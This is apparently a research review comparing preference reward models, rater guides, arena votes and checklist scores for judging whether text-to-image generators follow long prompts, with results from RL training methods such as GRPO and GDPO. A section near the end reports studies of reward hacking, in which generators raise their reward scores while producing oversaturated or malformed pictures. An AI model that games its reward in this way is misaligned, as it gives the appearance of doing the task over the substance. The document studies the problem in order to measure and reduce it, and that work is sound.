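The evidence on how carefully voters check is indirect. Google's raters struggled to check long prompts in full, and the raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed many inconsistencies even with a list to work through. Arena voters have no list and no pay, which suggests a low q on long prompts, though we can't estimate it from these studies. Arena voters should know what they asked for because they entered the prompt themselves, but someone who pasted in 400 words from a chatbot may not.

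Good looks might also lower q, just as a confident tone seemed to hide errors from those same raters, though this is still a guess for pictures. L would then affect the vote both through its own term and by hiding mistakes.

### Which qualities overall verdicts follow

Researchers can estimate what voters care about by having them judge the same pair of pictures both overall and on separate qualities. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) did this in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* They ran prompts from the public PartiPrompts collection through 14 leading open generators, many of them versions or offshoots of Stable Diffusion. More than 40 AI researchers then rated about 30 pairs of the resulting images each.

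The raters used a five-step scale that ran from the first picture being significantly better to the second being significantly better. They gave one overall rating and six others:

- aesthetics
- composition, meaning the location and number of things in the prompt
- objects, meaning whether the picture contains the relevant things from the prompt
- style and colour
- anatomy and the shape of objects
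- artifacts, such as stray sparkles or unrendered patches

Overall ratings correlated strongly with every quality except objects, and the correlation with aesthetics was among the strongest. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that people may not care very much whether an image contains the right objects.

The study found a weak link for one kind of requirement, not for adherence as a whole, so it supports the critics less than it seems to. Composition is also a matter of adherence, since under these definitions it includes "four loaves" and "to the left of the jug", and pictures that did better on composition also did better overall. Style is partly adherence too, because raters marked it as not relevant for many prompts that didn't specify a style.

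That link may be weak because the pictures in a pair rarely differed in their objects, rather than because raters cared little about objects. The prompts include "the Taj Mahal at sunrise" and "a tiger standing by some flowers". If both pictures contain a tiger and flowers, a rater can't use the objects to choose between them, however much objects matter to that rater. This is like the second row of the invented example, but with an even smaller difference. Some pictures must have been missing objects, because GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's better on objects than on any other quality (a correlation of 0.50), which is possible only if people saw a difference in at least some pairs. We would need to know how many such pairs there were to decide between the two explanations.

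The correlations also don't show how much each quality contributed to the overall rating. One person gave all seven ratings for a pair on one screen, so a rater who liked a picture may have rated it higher on everything else. Because each pair had only one rater, the main data can't separate that effect from a real link between the qualities. The raters' tastes do seem to have been fairly typical. On a subset that college students also rated, the two groups' ratings had correlations of 0.75 to 0.88, and scores built from the overall ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with those of imgsys, a public arena for open generators.

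ByteDance's regression is better suited to estimating weights because it included several qualities at once, and it gave prompt following the largest weight. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because ByteDance used one broad score for prompt following, which would cover location, number and style as well as objects. Together, the studies suggest that people do weigh adherence when they can see a difference in it, though neither used prompts with thirty requirements.

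### What raters and voters are asked to do

Some raters put looks first because their instructions tell them to. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by people who worked at Pinterest, reproduces the guide given to its hired raters. The guide has three criteria: fidelity, relevance (which covers following the prompt) and aesthetic quality. "Fidelity" here means that things have their proper shape, so that a dog has four legs and two eyes.

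When the criteria conflict, the guide tells raters that for most tasks "fidelity & aesthetic quality are more important than image-text alignment". The exception is a picture that clearly matches the text better, is only slightly worse in fidelity and has no defects that would disturb a viewer. In a worked example for the prompt "Colorful art fire", the researchers rank the more attractive picture above the more colourful one, reasoning that the attractive one matches the text well enough.

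Zhan, Ai and colleagues (2024) gave raters similar rules for *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation*, a study of software that rewrites users' prompts. Under these rules, a more attractive and better-rendered picture should win over one that "aligns only slightly better with the prompt". Raters should read the prompt carefully and give it more weight only when the two pictures are about equally appealing.

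Neither guide tells raters to ignore the prompt. The Pinterest guide says, for example, that if the prompt asks for a cat dressed as Napoleon, a picture without the cat should rank low. The rules matter most when the errors are small. The lovely bakery poster misses four of its twenty requirements, but a rater could reasonably call the dull poster only slightly more faithful. Under either guide, the lovely poster would then rank higher.

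These rules may have been used well beyond the two studies. Zhang and colleagues modelled their guide on the one for ImageReward, a widely used reward model trained on about 137,000 expert comparisons. Zhan and colleagues describe theirs as mainly the same as the one for HPSv2, the predecessor of HPSv3. If the original guides contain the same rules, as seems likely, part of those reward models' tendency to favour attractive images comes from the instructions given to raters rather than from people's own preferences. The size of that part is unknown because neither study had people judge the same pictures without the rules.

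Arena voters have no such guides, but the question they answer varies by site. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Artificial Analysis set up its arena at launch. The table compares that setup with two others.

| Site | What the voter decides | Who supplies the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | which output best fits the voter's needs | the voter |
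| GenAI Arena | left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad | the voter |
| Artificial Analysis, at launch | which picture better reflects the prompt | the site |

Artificial Analysis's question was nominally about adherence, so it should have raised a relative to b, but it is hard to tell whether it did. Midjourney v6 led the site's ranking at launch, winning 71% of its matches, and DALL-E 3 HD came a distant third. When Rapidata asked people which picture better reflected the caption, DALL-E 3 came out slightly ahead of Midjourney. Midjourney is known for attractive pictures, so voters on Artificial Analysis may have judged partly by looks despite the question. But the prompts differed, and the generator versions may have too, so this is only a hint.

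Google's tests of Imagen 3 are better evidence on how the wording of the question affects raters' choices. On the designers' prompts, the same system came first on both preference and adherence, so the wording may matter less than it seems to, at least when raters can easily see which picture follows the prompt.

The source of the prompt could also matter. A voter who typed the prompt knows which details are important, while a voter who receives one from the site has to read it first. But a voter who is asked a question about the prompt has a reason to read it. Both factors affect q, and it isn't obvious which arrangement gives the higher value.

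### What scorers built on CLIP can see

Reward models inherit some of their limits from the networks they are built on. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore, and ImageReward starts from a similar network called BLIP. Developers then train these networks further on people's choices between pictures.

CLIP learned by matching pictures with their captions. To find the caption for a photograph of a cat and a jug among a batch of unrelated captions, a network only has to recognise a cat and a jug, and seldom has to detect which is on the left. Exact counts seldom matter either, because a caption about loaves of bread will usually be the best match whether the photograph shows four loaves or five. Training therefore does little to make CLIP record relations and exact counts. CLIP also reduces each picture to one fixed-length list of numbers, which leaves limited room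 for the thirty separate facts in a long prompt.

Parthasarathy and colleagues make a related argument about larger vision-language models, many of which take in pictures through an encoder like CLIP. They attribute the models' relative strength on objects and weakness on spatial reasoning to this training on captions. In one relevant test, they made pictures of two household objects, one above, below, to the left or to the right of the other, and asked whether the arrangement matched the prompt. Guessing would be right about half the time.

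| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| A person | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% |
| LLaVA, a small open model, before extra training | 52% |
| LLaVA after training on this task | 91.2% |

The extra training changed LLaVA's language model and the layer that connects it to the image encoder, but apparently not the encoder itself. If so, the encoder already carried information about direction, and the model hadn't learned to use it. That fits the captioning explanation but doesn't prove it. The test also didn't cover counting or directly measure CLIP-based reward models, which may do worse because they compare one summary of the picture with one summary of the text.

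These limits don't necessarily lower a reward model's agreement with people. On the overall ratings in the same study, PickScore's correlation with the human raters was 0.50, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.46. A scorer that can't check details can evidently match people's verdicts on short prompts about as well as a much larger model. Good agreement on short prompts is therefore little reassurance about long ones, where quality depends more on the details.

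### Prompts that ask for an unattractive picture

Poor understanding is only one reason that reward models favour looks. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) separated understanding from taste by using prompts that call for an ugly picture. Their paper, *Position*, argues that developers should stop training generators towards a single standard of beauty.

The researchers took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite each to specify two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as dim lighting, clashing colours or blur. Generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt, and the researchers counted how often it gave the higher score to the picture that followed that prompt better, as judged by a large vision-language model. The vision-language model's judgements agreed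 well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In a second test, the researchers generated pictures of happy people and edited only the emotion, changing it to anger, fear or sadness. They then gave the scorers prompts that described the negative emotion. This test is better controlled because the two pictures are meant to differ only in the emotion. The table shows how often each scorer chose the right picture.

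| Scorer | Trained on human preferences | Unattractive pictures | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | no | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| CLIP | no | 91.3% | – | – | – |
| PickScore | yes | 85.1% | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | yes | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv2 (version 2.1 in the first test) | yes | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | yes | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance (50%) on all four. In one example, the prompt asked for poor lighting, visual noise and no background detail. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 11.56 and the one that followed the prompt 0.17.

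BLIP and CLIP, which were not trained on preferences, usually picked the right picture, so the prompts weren't too hard for networks of this kind. Training on preferences is therefore the likelier cause of the errors. In the two-term model, that training would have raised b until appearance overrode a difference in adherence that the underlying network could detect. The comparison is most direct for ImageReward, which starts from BLIP, and HPSv2, which starts from CLIP.

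This is consistent with the point about relations and counts. A single summary of an image can record gloomy light or a sad face, because these affect the whole picture or its main subject. It may miss a cat on the wrong side of a jug, which is a relation between two objects. A reward model may fail to penalise the misplaced cat because it can't detect the error, but mark down gloomy light that the prompt requested because it scores sunny images higher.

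HPSv3's data selection may have made the problem worse. According to Guo and colleagues, annotators had to match professional artists' judgements 80% of the time, and the model was trained only on pairs for which confidence in the annotators' agreement was above 95%. This removes careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which careful people differ, and people are especially likely to differ when one picture is prettier and the other more accurate. HPSv3's training data would therefore have included few examples of that conflict, though nobody has checked how many such pairs the filter removed.

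HPSv3 also gave lower scores to professional photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 such photographs and compared each with a clean generated picture of the same subject, using a prompt that asked for the photographer's style. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15.

The tests set beauty directly against the prompt, which makes the difference in appeal about as large as it can be. Few people want a bakery poster to be ugly, and a reward model that fails these tests might still penalise a misspelt headline. The results also vary too much to support a claim about reward models in general, since PickScore was right 85% of the time. They describe trained networks rather than human voters, and someone who asked for a blurred, gloomy photograph would probably be pleased to get one.

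### When a good overall impression raises every mark

A final mechanism affects automatic judges that score one quality at a time. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-Ended Image Quality Perception*, argue that a vision-language model asked about an unfamiliar quality tends to judge how good the picture is overall instead, which they call holistic bias. Human raters show a similar bias when they like a picture and score it higher on everything.

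They measure it with a "holistic override rate". People and the model both mark each picture from 1 to 5 on a particular quality, and then

override rate = (pictures that people mark 3 or below and the model marks 4 or above) / (all pictures that people mark 3 or below)

If people score 50 pictures 3 or below for some quality, and the model scores 22 of those 4 or above, the override rate is 44%. Tang and colleagues report a similar rate, 44.4%, for direct scoring of loosely defined qualities such as "human vitality". For "tactile satisfaction", the rate for existing methods reached 58.8%.

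The rate fell to 8.6% with PACE, the researchers' own system, which works much like a checklist. A language model splits the quality into three to five visible parts. Human vitality, for instance, might become candidness, facial expression and how well the subject stands out. The system then writes questions about each part, with answers such as yes, medium and no, and averages the results. People mark four sample pictures before scoring, and the system also compares each new picture with the best and worst of those.

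The fall from 44.4% to 8.6% suggests that narrow questions keep a judge model focused on the quality at issue, as supporters of checklists would expect. But the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the override rate counts only marks that are too high, so a model that gave every picture a 2 would have a perfect rate of zero. Second, PACE confines its marks to the range between the human marks for the best and worst samples. If people gave those samples 4.5 and 1.5, a picture would have to get at least five-sixths of the way up that range to reach 4. If they gave the best sample less than 4, no picture could reach 4, and the override rate would be zero whatever the questions were. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the narrower scale.

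The name "override rate" also implies a cause that the formula doesn't test. A model that marked every picture too high, attractive or not, would have a high override rate too. To show that attractiveness raised the marks, the researchers would need to find that the model overrated attractive pictures more often than plain ones that people had marked equally low on the quality in question. To apply to the dispute about rankings, the test would have to measure adherence and use pictures made from long prompts.

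## What happens when models are trained on each kind of score

A reward model's bias toward attractive pictures can do more damage in training, where the generator learns to make whatever scores highly, than in a ranking, where the bias can only put a generator in the wrong place. Training also gives a more direct test of the two kinds of score. Researchers can train copies of one generator on a preference score, a checklist or both, and see what each copy gains and loses.

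### How a score trains a generator

Most of these experiments use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that researchers first applied to language models working on mathematics. The generator makes several pictures from one prompt, with some randomness so that they differ. A reward model or a checklist scores each picture, and the method compares each score with the others in the group:

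advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. Training then makes the generator slightly more likely to repeat the steps that led to pictures with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat those that led to the others. This can reinforce even a poor picture if it scores higher than the others made from the same prompt. Ban and colleagues used 48 prompts at a time, with 24 pictures per prompt, and trained for at least a thousand steps.

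The simplest way to train on two rewards is to add them, but then the reward with the larger spread determines the result. In an invented example, a generator makes four bakery posters. A preference model scores each poster from roughly 0 to 15, and a checklist scores each from 0 to 1, based on the share of twenty requirements it meets.

| Poster | Preference score | Checklist score | Advantage from the plain sum | Advantage with separate normalising |
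|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0.60 | +1.12 | −0.28 |
| B | 10 | 0.90 | +0.84 | +1.51 |
| C | 6 | 0.95 | −0.74 | +0.31 |
| D | 5 | 0.75 | −1.22 | −1.54 |

Poster A is the prettiest but misses eight requirements, yet it gets the highest reward if we add the preference and checklist scores without rescaling them. The preference scores have a standard deviation of about 2.5, compared with about 0.14 for the checklist scores, so the checklist hardly affects the total.

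Group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO) prevents this by normalising each reward before adding them:

advantage = (preference − its mean) / its standard deviation + (checklist − its mean) / its standard deviation

Both rewards now count equally. Poster B, which does well on both, gets the strongest push, and A gets a slightly negative one. Multiplying the checklist score by about 19 would have balanced this group too, but the spreads change between prompts and during training, so no single multiplier would work for every group.

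If the preference model's scores had instead differed only by hundredths, the checklist would have dominated the plain sum, and GDPO would have shifted weight towards looks.

### Training on one reward at a time

Ban and colleagues trained two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-Medium) and FLUX.1-dev (FLUX), on about 10,000 ordinary arena prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

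Training SD3.5-Medium on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33% and lowered its adherence by about 14%. Training on the checklist alone raised adherence by 8% but didn't raise either HPSv3 or PickScore. The percentages can't be compared with each other because HPSv3's scale is arbitrary. But the directions of the changes are consistent with the earlier finding that HPSv3 often scores a pleasant picture higher than one that follows the prompt.

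The same conflict was milder in FLUX. Training on PickScore lowered adherence by 1.1%. Training on the checklist raised adherence by 6.8% but lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both rewards with GDPO raised adherence by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%.

Oddly, adding PickScore to the checklist improved adherence more than using the checklist alone. Cleaner, better-drawn objects might pass more of the checklist's questions, or the difference might be luck, since there was only one training run of each kind. Either way, a developer doesn't always have to give up one quality to improve the other.

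### Results on the hard prompts

The conflict looks weaker on Arena-T2I Hard. The table shows adherence on its 310 prompts for the same two generators, before and after training. It also shows the win rate of each trained version of SD3.5-Medium against the untrained one on the 1,000 ordinary prompts. For these comparisons, Gemini 3 Flash gave one overall verdict per pair, based on both adherence and visual quality.

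| Reward used in training | SD3.5-Medium, adherence | SD3.5-Medium, contests won against untrained version | FLUX, adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | – | 0.446 |
| PickScore | 0.353 | 52.2% | 0.463 |
| HPSv3 | 0.281 | 32.9% | 0.468 |
| ImageReward | 0.331 | 32.8% | 0.425 |
| Four preference-based rewards together | 0.322 | 38.2% | 0.461 |
| Checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 60.9% | 0.529 |

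PickScore training raised adherence on both generators, and HPSv3 training raised it on FLUX. The 14% loss under HPSv3 is therefore specific to that reward on one generator, rather than a general effect of training on preferences. PickScore training appears to have lowered FLUX's adherence on ordinary prompts while raising it on hard ones. These two results may come from different points in training, because the curves for ordinary prompts stop at 1,250 steps while the FLUX runs continued for at least 2,000.

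The combined reward still did best by a clear margin. On a prompt with 31 requirements, it raised the number that SD3.5-Medium met from about ten to between twelve and thirteen. Checklist training improved these open generators but did not bring them close to the best. The highest-scoring trained version of FLUX reached 0.529, about the same as Ideogram's model, which came last of the eleven leading systems.

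The four-reward ensemble combined PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained to score both looks and prompt following. Training SD3.5-Medium on the ensemble left its adherence almost unchanged, but it lost more than 60% of contests against the untrained version. On FLUX, the ensemble roughly broke even, winning 51.0% of contests against the untrained version, while PickScore alone won 60.8%. Ban and colleagues conclude that adding more preference rewards amplifies a bias towards looks that all four share, but their figures don't isolate that cause. Poor adherence can't easily explain the SD3.5-Medium losses, since adherence barely changed. The researchers also combined the four rewards with fixed weights, whereas they used GDPO for the checklist and PickScore.

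The table has no row for the checklist alone, so it is hard to tell how much PickScore contributed. The closest check on the training method is a simpler approach modelled on DreamSync, in which the generator makes eight pictures per prompt and learns to imitate the best one. With pictures selected by both PickScore and the checklist, this approach reached 0.351 on SD3.5-Medium and 0.492 on FLUX. On FLUX, selecting pictures this way improved adherence even without reinforcement learning, though GDPO improved it more using the same two measures.

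### The human votes

A judge model decided those contests, so Ban and colleagues also had people vote. They compared the SD3.5-Medium version trained on the checklist and PickScore with each of six rivals and collected 1,899 votes. Voters chose between two pictures, couldn't declare a tie, and didn't see the judge model's verdict.

| Rival | Votes | Combined version won, people | Combined version won, Gemini 3 Flash |
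|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 223 | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Four-reward ensemble | 242 | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| DreamSync method | 211 | 64.9% | 74.2% |
| HPSv3 | 189 | 63.0% | 77.3% |
| PickScore | 274 | 56.2% | 59.8% |
| Untrained SD3.5-Medium | 760 | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Overall, the combined version won 64.1% of the votes. The comparison with ImageReward raised that average considerably, which the researchers tentatively attribute to visible defects in ImageReward's pictures. The comparison with PickScore is the most relevant, because the two versions differ mainly in whether training included the checklist. The combined version won 56.2% of the 274 votes in that comparison, with a margin of error of about six points, so the result only just counts as a win.

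Gemini, the judge model, picked the same winner as people did in all six pairings, but it overstated the combined version's lead in five of them. It overstated the lead over HPSv3 by 14 points, so people evidently rated HPSv3's pictures more favorably than Gemini did.

The combined version had the highest adherence and beat every rival in the vote, but rivals with better adherence didn't consistently do better against it. HPSv3's version had the lowest adherence of the six rivals on the hard prompts but won 37% of its votes against the combined version, while ImageReward's had better adherence and won under 5%. Across all six, the Spearman correlation between adherence and success in the vote is about 0.09, calculated from the published figures. Six models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, and the voters judged ordinary prompts rather than the hard ones. Still, the votes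 show that people liked the combined version's pictures, but not that they noticed its better adherence.

### When the overall verdict and adherence disagree

Ban and colleagues also compared their method with five variations. The first drops the dependency rule, so an image can still earn a mark on a question about a missing object. The second asks the same 15 general questions about every prompt, such as whether the key objects are present. The third replaces PickScore with a second checklist about looks. The fourth follows RubricRL, an earlier method in which a language model writes a single list of questions that mixes adherence and looks, with no dependencies. The fifth uses a plain sum instead of GDPO.

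For each contest, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out its reasoning on several criteria before naming an overall winner. The researchers searched that reasoning for words that showed which picture it judged to match the prompt better. The table shows how often their standard method beat each variation. A figure below 50% means the variation won more often.

| Variation | Standard method won, overall | Standard method won, adherence |
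|---|---|---|
| No dependency rule | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| Fifteen general questions | 53.4% | 62.1% |
| Checklist for looks in place of PickScore | 51.7% | 39.7% |
| RubricRL | about 53% | 45.2% |
| Plain sum in place of GDPO | 51.3% | 42.8% |

The standard method ranks first on the overall verdict, but on adherence it ranks below three of the five variations, including the plain sum that GDPO is meant to improve on.

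The pattern makes sense given how much weight each method puts on adherence. The standard method splits the reward equally between the checklist and PickScore. In the version with two checklists, an average prompt has about 18 questions on adherence and 11 on looks, so adherence supplies nearly two-thirds of the marks. The plain sum would also favour adherence if checklist scores varied more within a group than PickScore did. In that case GDPO would have increased PickScore's influence relative to the checklist's, whereas with the invented posters it increased the checklist's.

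The adherence column may be unreliable because the keyword search couldn't classify 30% to 40% of the judgements. The version with two checklists won 60.3% of the classified judgements, and it would lose its lead only if it won fewer than about a third of the unclassified ones. That seems unlikely if most of those were close calls, but the search might have missed one kind of answer more often than another. RubricRL's lead is smaller, so it would be easier to overturn.

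The overall column is also limited, because with 1,000 prompts its margin of error is up to about three points either way. Its 51.3% and 51.7% are therefore indistinguishable from an even split, so the column gives no good reason to prefer the standard method to the plain sum or the two checklists.

Ban and colleagues describe the standard method as a compromise and attribute its narrow win over the plain sum to aesthetics. The data can't support that explanation, because their "aesthetics" figures are nearly the same measurement as the overall win rates. The figures come from the judge's single overall score, which its instructions define as how much better one picture is across most criteria. For the earlier contests on SD3.5-Medium, they match the overall win rates to within about 0.2 points.

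An overall verdict can thus be nearly even when one model follows prompts much better than the other. Critics make this complaint about arena votes, and it applies equally to the test that Ban and colleagues use for most of their results. They kept GDPO because their main evaluation measures the overall verdict. A developer who tunes a generator this way will give up adherence whenever that brings a small gain elsewhere, and won't notice the loss without measuring adherence separately.

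The same breakdown also contains evidence for the checklist. The combined version of SD3.5-Medium beat the version trained on PickScore alone in 72.4% of the adherence judgements but only 59.8% of the overall verdicts, so the overall verdict again understated a difference in adherence. The figures for FLUX were similar.

### Generators that learn to exploit their rewards

Training on an imperfect score can raise the score while making the pictures worse, which researchers call reward hacking. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked for it under both kinds of reward in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. Two of the four researchers also worked on Arena-T2I Hard, so the studies aren't fully independent.

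The researchers trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, an open image generator. One reward was HPSv2, the preference model. Two others measured how well a picture matched its prompt. One of these was Grounding DINO, an object detector, and the other was a vision-language model trained to judge the match, which the researchers call ORM.

Each reward mostly improved the measures most similar to it and lowered others. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated pictures with less accurate object placement. Training on the two matching rewards produced simple scenes with the requested objects clearly visible, but lowered appearance scores. Combining HPSv2 with the object detector weakened both effects.

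Under every reward, the generators drew malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards hadn't prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, with one clean and one malformed picture in each. HPSv2 gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149, because both still count a bent racket as a racket.

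A checklist based on the prompt should also fail to measure how well objects are drawn, so a generator trained on one could learn to pass with badly drawn objects. This is an inference, since neither matching reward was a checklist of the kind Ban and colleagues used, but it is a good reason to add a second reward for picture quality.

Hong and colleagues added their own reward, which uses a small vision-language model to check pictures for unintended defects. For the larger Janus-Pro trained with HPSv2, adding this reward raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.653 to 0.582, on a test scored by GPT-4o. The unnatural colour had evidently contributed to the higher aesthetic score.

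The two rewards did not have neatly opposite effects on adherence. The table gives scores for consistency with the prompt on WISE, a test whose prompts depend on general knowledge. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce an image of mooncakes.

| Reward used in training | Smaller Janus-Pro | Larger Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.434 |
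| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.416 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.445 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.442 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.478 |

Training on HPSv2 improved the smaller generator's consistency more than training on the object detector's score did, but it lowered the larger generator's consistency. A weak generator may have more to gain from any training that makes its pictures recognisable. On the larger generator, combining the two scores worked better than using either alone, as Ban and colleagues also found on FLUX.

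The training method can matter as much as the reward. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, 2025) used several methods to train FLUX on the same preference model, HPSv2.1. They measured adherence with GenEval, a test of short prompts about objects and how they are arranged. Trained annotators also rated the pictures.

| Training method | GenEval | Pictures rated excellent overall |
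|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 5.3% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.585 | 3.7% |
| ReFL | 0.656 | 3.1% |
| SRPO, the researchers' own | 0.665 | 29.4% |

DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO, raised the HPSv2.1 score but lowered both adherence and the human ratings, which is a clear case of reward hacking. SRPO had the same reward to work with and lost little adherence. It scores each picture against two versions of the prompt, one with a phrase for a wanted quality, such as realism, and one with a phrase for an unwanted quality. It then trains on the difference:

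reward = score with the wanted phrase − score with the unwanted phrase

Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish pictures, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. A bias towards red raises both scores about equally, so subtracting one from the other largely removes the bias.

SRPO's results also show that overall ratings can rise sharply without better prompt adherence. The share of pictures rated excellent overall rose more than fivefold, while the GenEval score fell slightly. Realism seems to account for much of the improvement, since the share rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%.

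### A preference reward that improved adherence

The strongest evidence that preference training can help adherence comes from *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). In this method, a judge model compares every pair of pictures in a group instead of scoring each picture separately. Each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of eight, a picture that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71.

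The researchers trained FLUX on 5,000 prompts and tested it on UniGenBench, their own set of 600 prompts. Each UniGenBench prompt has one to five points to check, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each point as met or missed. T2I-CompBench is an older test by other researchers.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 49.18 |
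| UnifiedReward, separate scores | 63.62 | 50.20 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 51.85 |

Pairwise training raised the score for rendering text from 32.18 to 47.13 and the score for prompts that need logical reasoning from 30.91 to 44.09. It also gave the best results on all four measures of image quality, so the gains in accuracy did not appear to make the images look worse.

Training on HPSv2 again lowered adherence overall. On T2I-CompBench, it improved colours, shapes and textures, but lowered the score for placing objects in two dimensions from 28.01 to 22.06 and the score for counting from 61.88 to 56.34. This pattern fits the limits of CLIP, the network HPSv2 starts from, since a generator can't learn where to place objects from a reward that doesn't distinguish their positions.

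Wang and colleagues attribute their method's success to avoiding what they call an "illusory advantage" in ordinary GRPO. When pictures in a group get nearly equal scores, dividing by the small standard deviation turns tiny differences into large advantages. Four posters with scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283 would get the same advantages as four with scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, even if the differences in the first group were just noise. They argue that win rates spread the pictures out more and depend less on small errors in the scores.

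The larger spread can't be the whole explanation, because Pref-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives both kinds of reward the same spread. If the judge model ranks eight nearly identical pictures from best to worst, their advantages will be as large as those of eight very different ones. The gain more likely comes from the judge ranking pictures better when it compares them directly, as the tests of judge models on human-labelled pairs would suggest.

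It could also come from a better judge. The comparisons used UnifiedReward-Think, while the separate scores came from UnifiedReward, a related model. A fair test of the format would use the same judge for both.

The same arithmetic creates a risk in GDPO. If 24 pictures have almost the same checklist score and the small differences come from the judge model's mistakes, GDPO will still give those mistakes as much weight as a real difference in preference. Long checklists make this less likely only if the judge's mistakes tend to cancel out.

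Pref-GRPO shows that a preference reward needn't reduce adherence. Its prompts had at most five points to check, the range where human preference and adherence also agreed in ByteDance's study. These tests don't show whether a judge comparing two pictures would still attend to a prompt with 30 requirements.

### Checklist rewards for text and code

Checklists have an advantage with text that they lack with pictures, because a program can check some requirements exactly. Researchers who train language models have adopted checklists too. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues gave their conclusion as the title of their paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, which Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite in *AesCode*.

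In *AesCode*, Gao and colleagues trained a model to write web code that a browser turns into posters, slides and dashboards. If the bakery's poster were made this way, its headline would be text in the code, and a program could compare it with TEN YEARS OF BREAD letter by letter.

Six of their seven rewards are programmed checks on things like required text, overflow at the page's edge and data in tables. The seventh is a checklist about visual design. To build it, the researchers first have an image generator draw the requested page as a guide to layout and style. They describe the intended page as a graph of its elements and the relations between them, then derive yes/no questions from the graph. A vision-language model answers these questions about the finished page.

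Researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model with different rewards for visual design to see what the checklist contributed. "Rules" is the average result of programmed checks, and "visual" covers content, layout and style.

| Reward for visual design | Rules | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and white space only | 91.03 | 68.12 |
| The same, plus one overall score from a vision-language model | 89.20 | 68.91 |
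| The same, plus a CLIP score | 89.14 | 70.49 |
| The same, plus a checklist written without the graph | 90.05 | 72.61 |
| The same, plus the checklist from the graph | 90.07 | 75.80 |

In *AesCode*, training on one overall score improved the visual result by less than a point, while training on the full checklist improved it by almost eight. For visual quality, Ban and colleagues instead preferred PickScore, a reward model trained on human choices. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because PickScore's lead over their checklist on looks was within the margin of error and the checklist needed about ten times as much computation. The questions also differ, since *AesCode* ties them to a particular design, while Ban and colleagues ask more generally whether things look natural or harmonious.

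The test somewhat favours training on a checklist, because the visual score is the share of yes answers to another checklist, with about 36 questions per page. Gao and colleagues found that this score agreed with people's choices between two pages 80.66% of the time, which supports its use. But a model trained to satisfy yes/no questions may still do better on such a test than it would when judged by people.

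GDPO helped here as well. Replacing it with ordinary GRPO lowered the visual result from 75.80 to 70.68 and left the result on the rules almost unchanged, at 90.32 against 90.07. In the plain sum, the reward for requirements that a program could check had crowded out the reward for design, and normalising restored it. GDPO also appears to have improved looks more than adherence in Arena-T2I Hard's generators, so a developer who mainly wants prompts followed may do better to give the checklist extra weight.

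## How far checklist scores can be trusted

A program can't check a picture as exactly as it can check web code, so a picture's checklist score is only as reliable as the decomposer's questions and the judge model's answers.

### Errors by the judge model

Ban and colleagues tested three judge models on 100 real arena prompts. They made one picture per prompt with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an older generator, and had a person answer all 1,810 checklist questions by hand. Gemini 3 Flash, which produced the Arena-T2I Hard ranking, answered 93.0% of the questions correctly. Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers used in training, answered 91.9% correctly.

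These figures make the judges look better than they are, because most of the right answers were yes. The person answered yes to 1,268 questions, no to 505 and "irrelevant" to 37, so a judge that always said yes would have scored 70% without looking at the pictures. Specificity, the share of missed requirements that a judge marks as missed, is more informative. It was 0.81 to 0.85 for the two better judges but only 0.49 for the third, Qwen3-VL-32B, which therefore accepted about half of the missed requirements. That judge's reported accuracy was only about five points below the best (the published error rates imply a gap closer to eight), so accuracy alone would hardly have revealed the problem.

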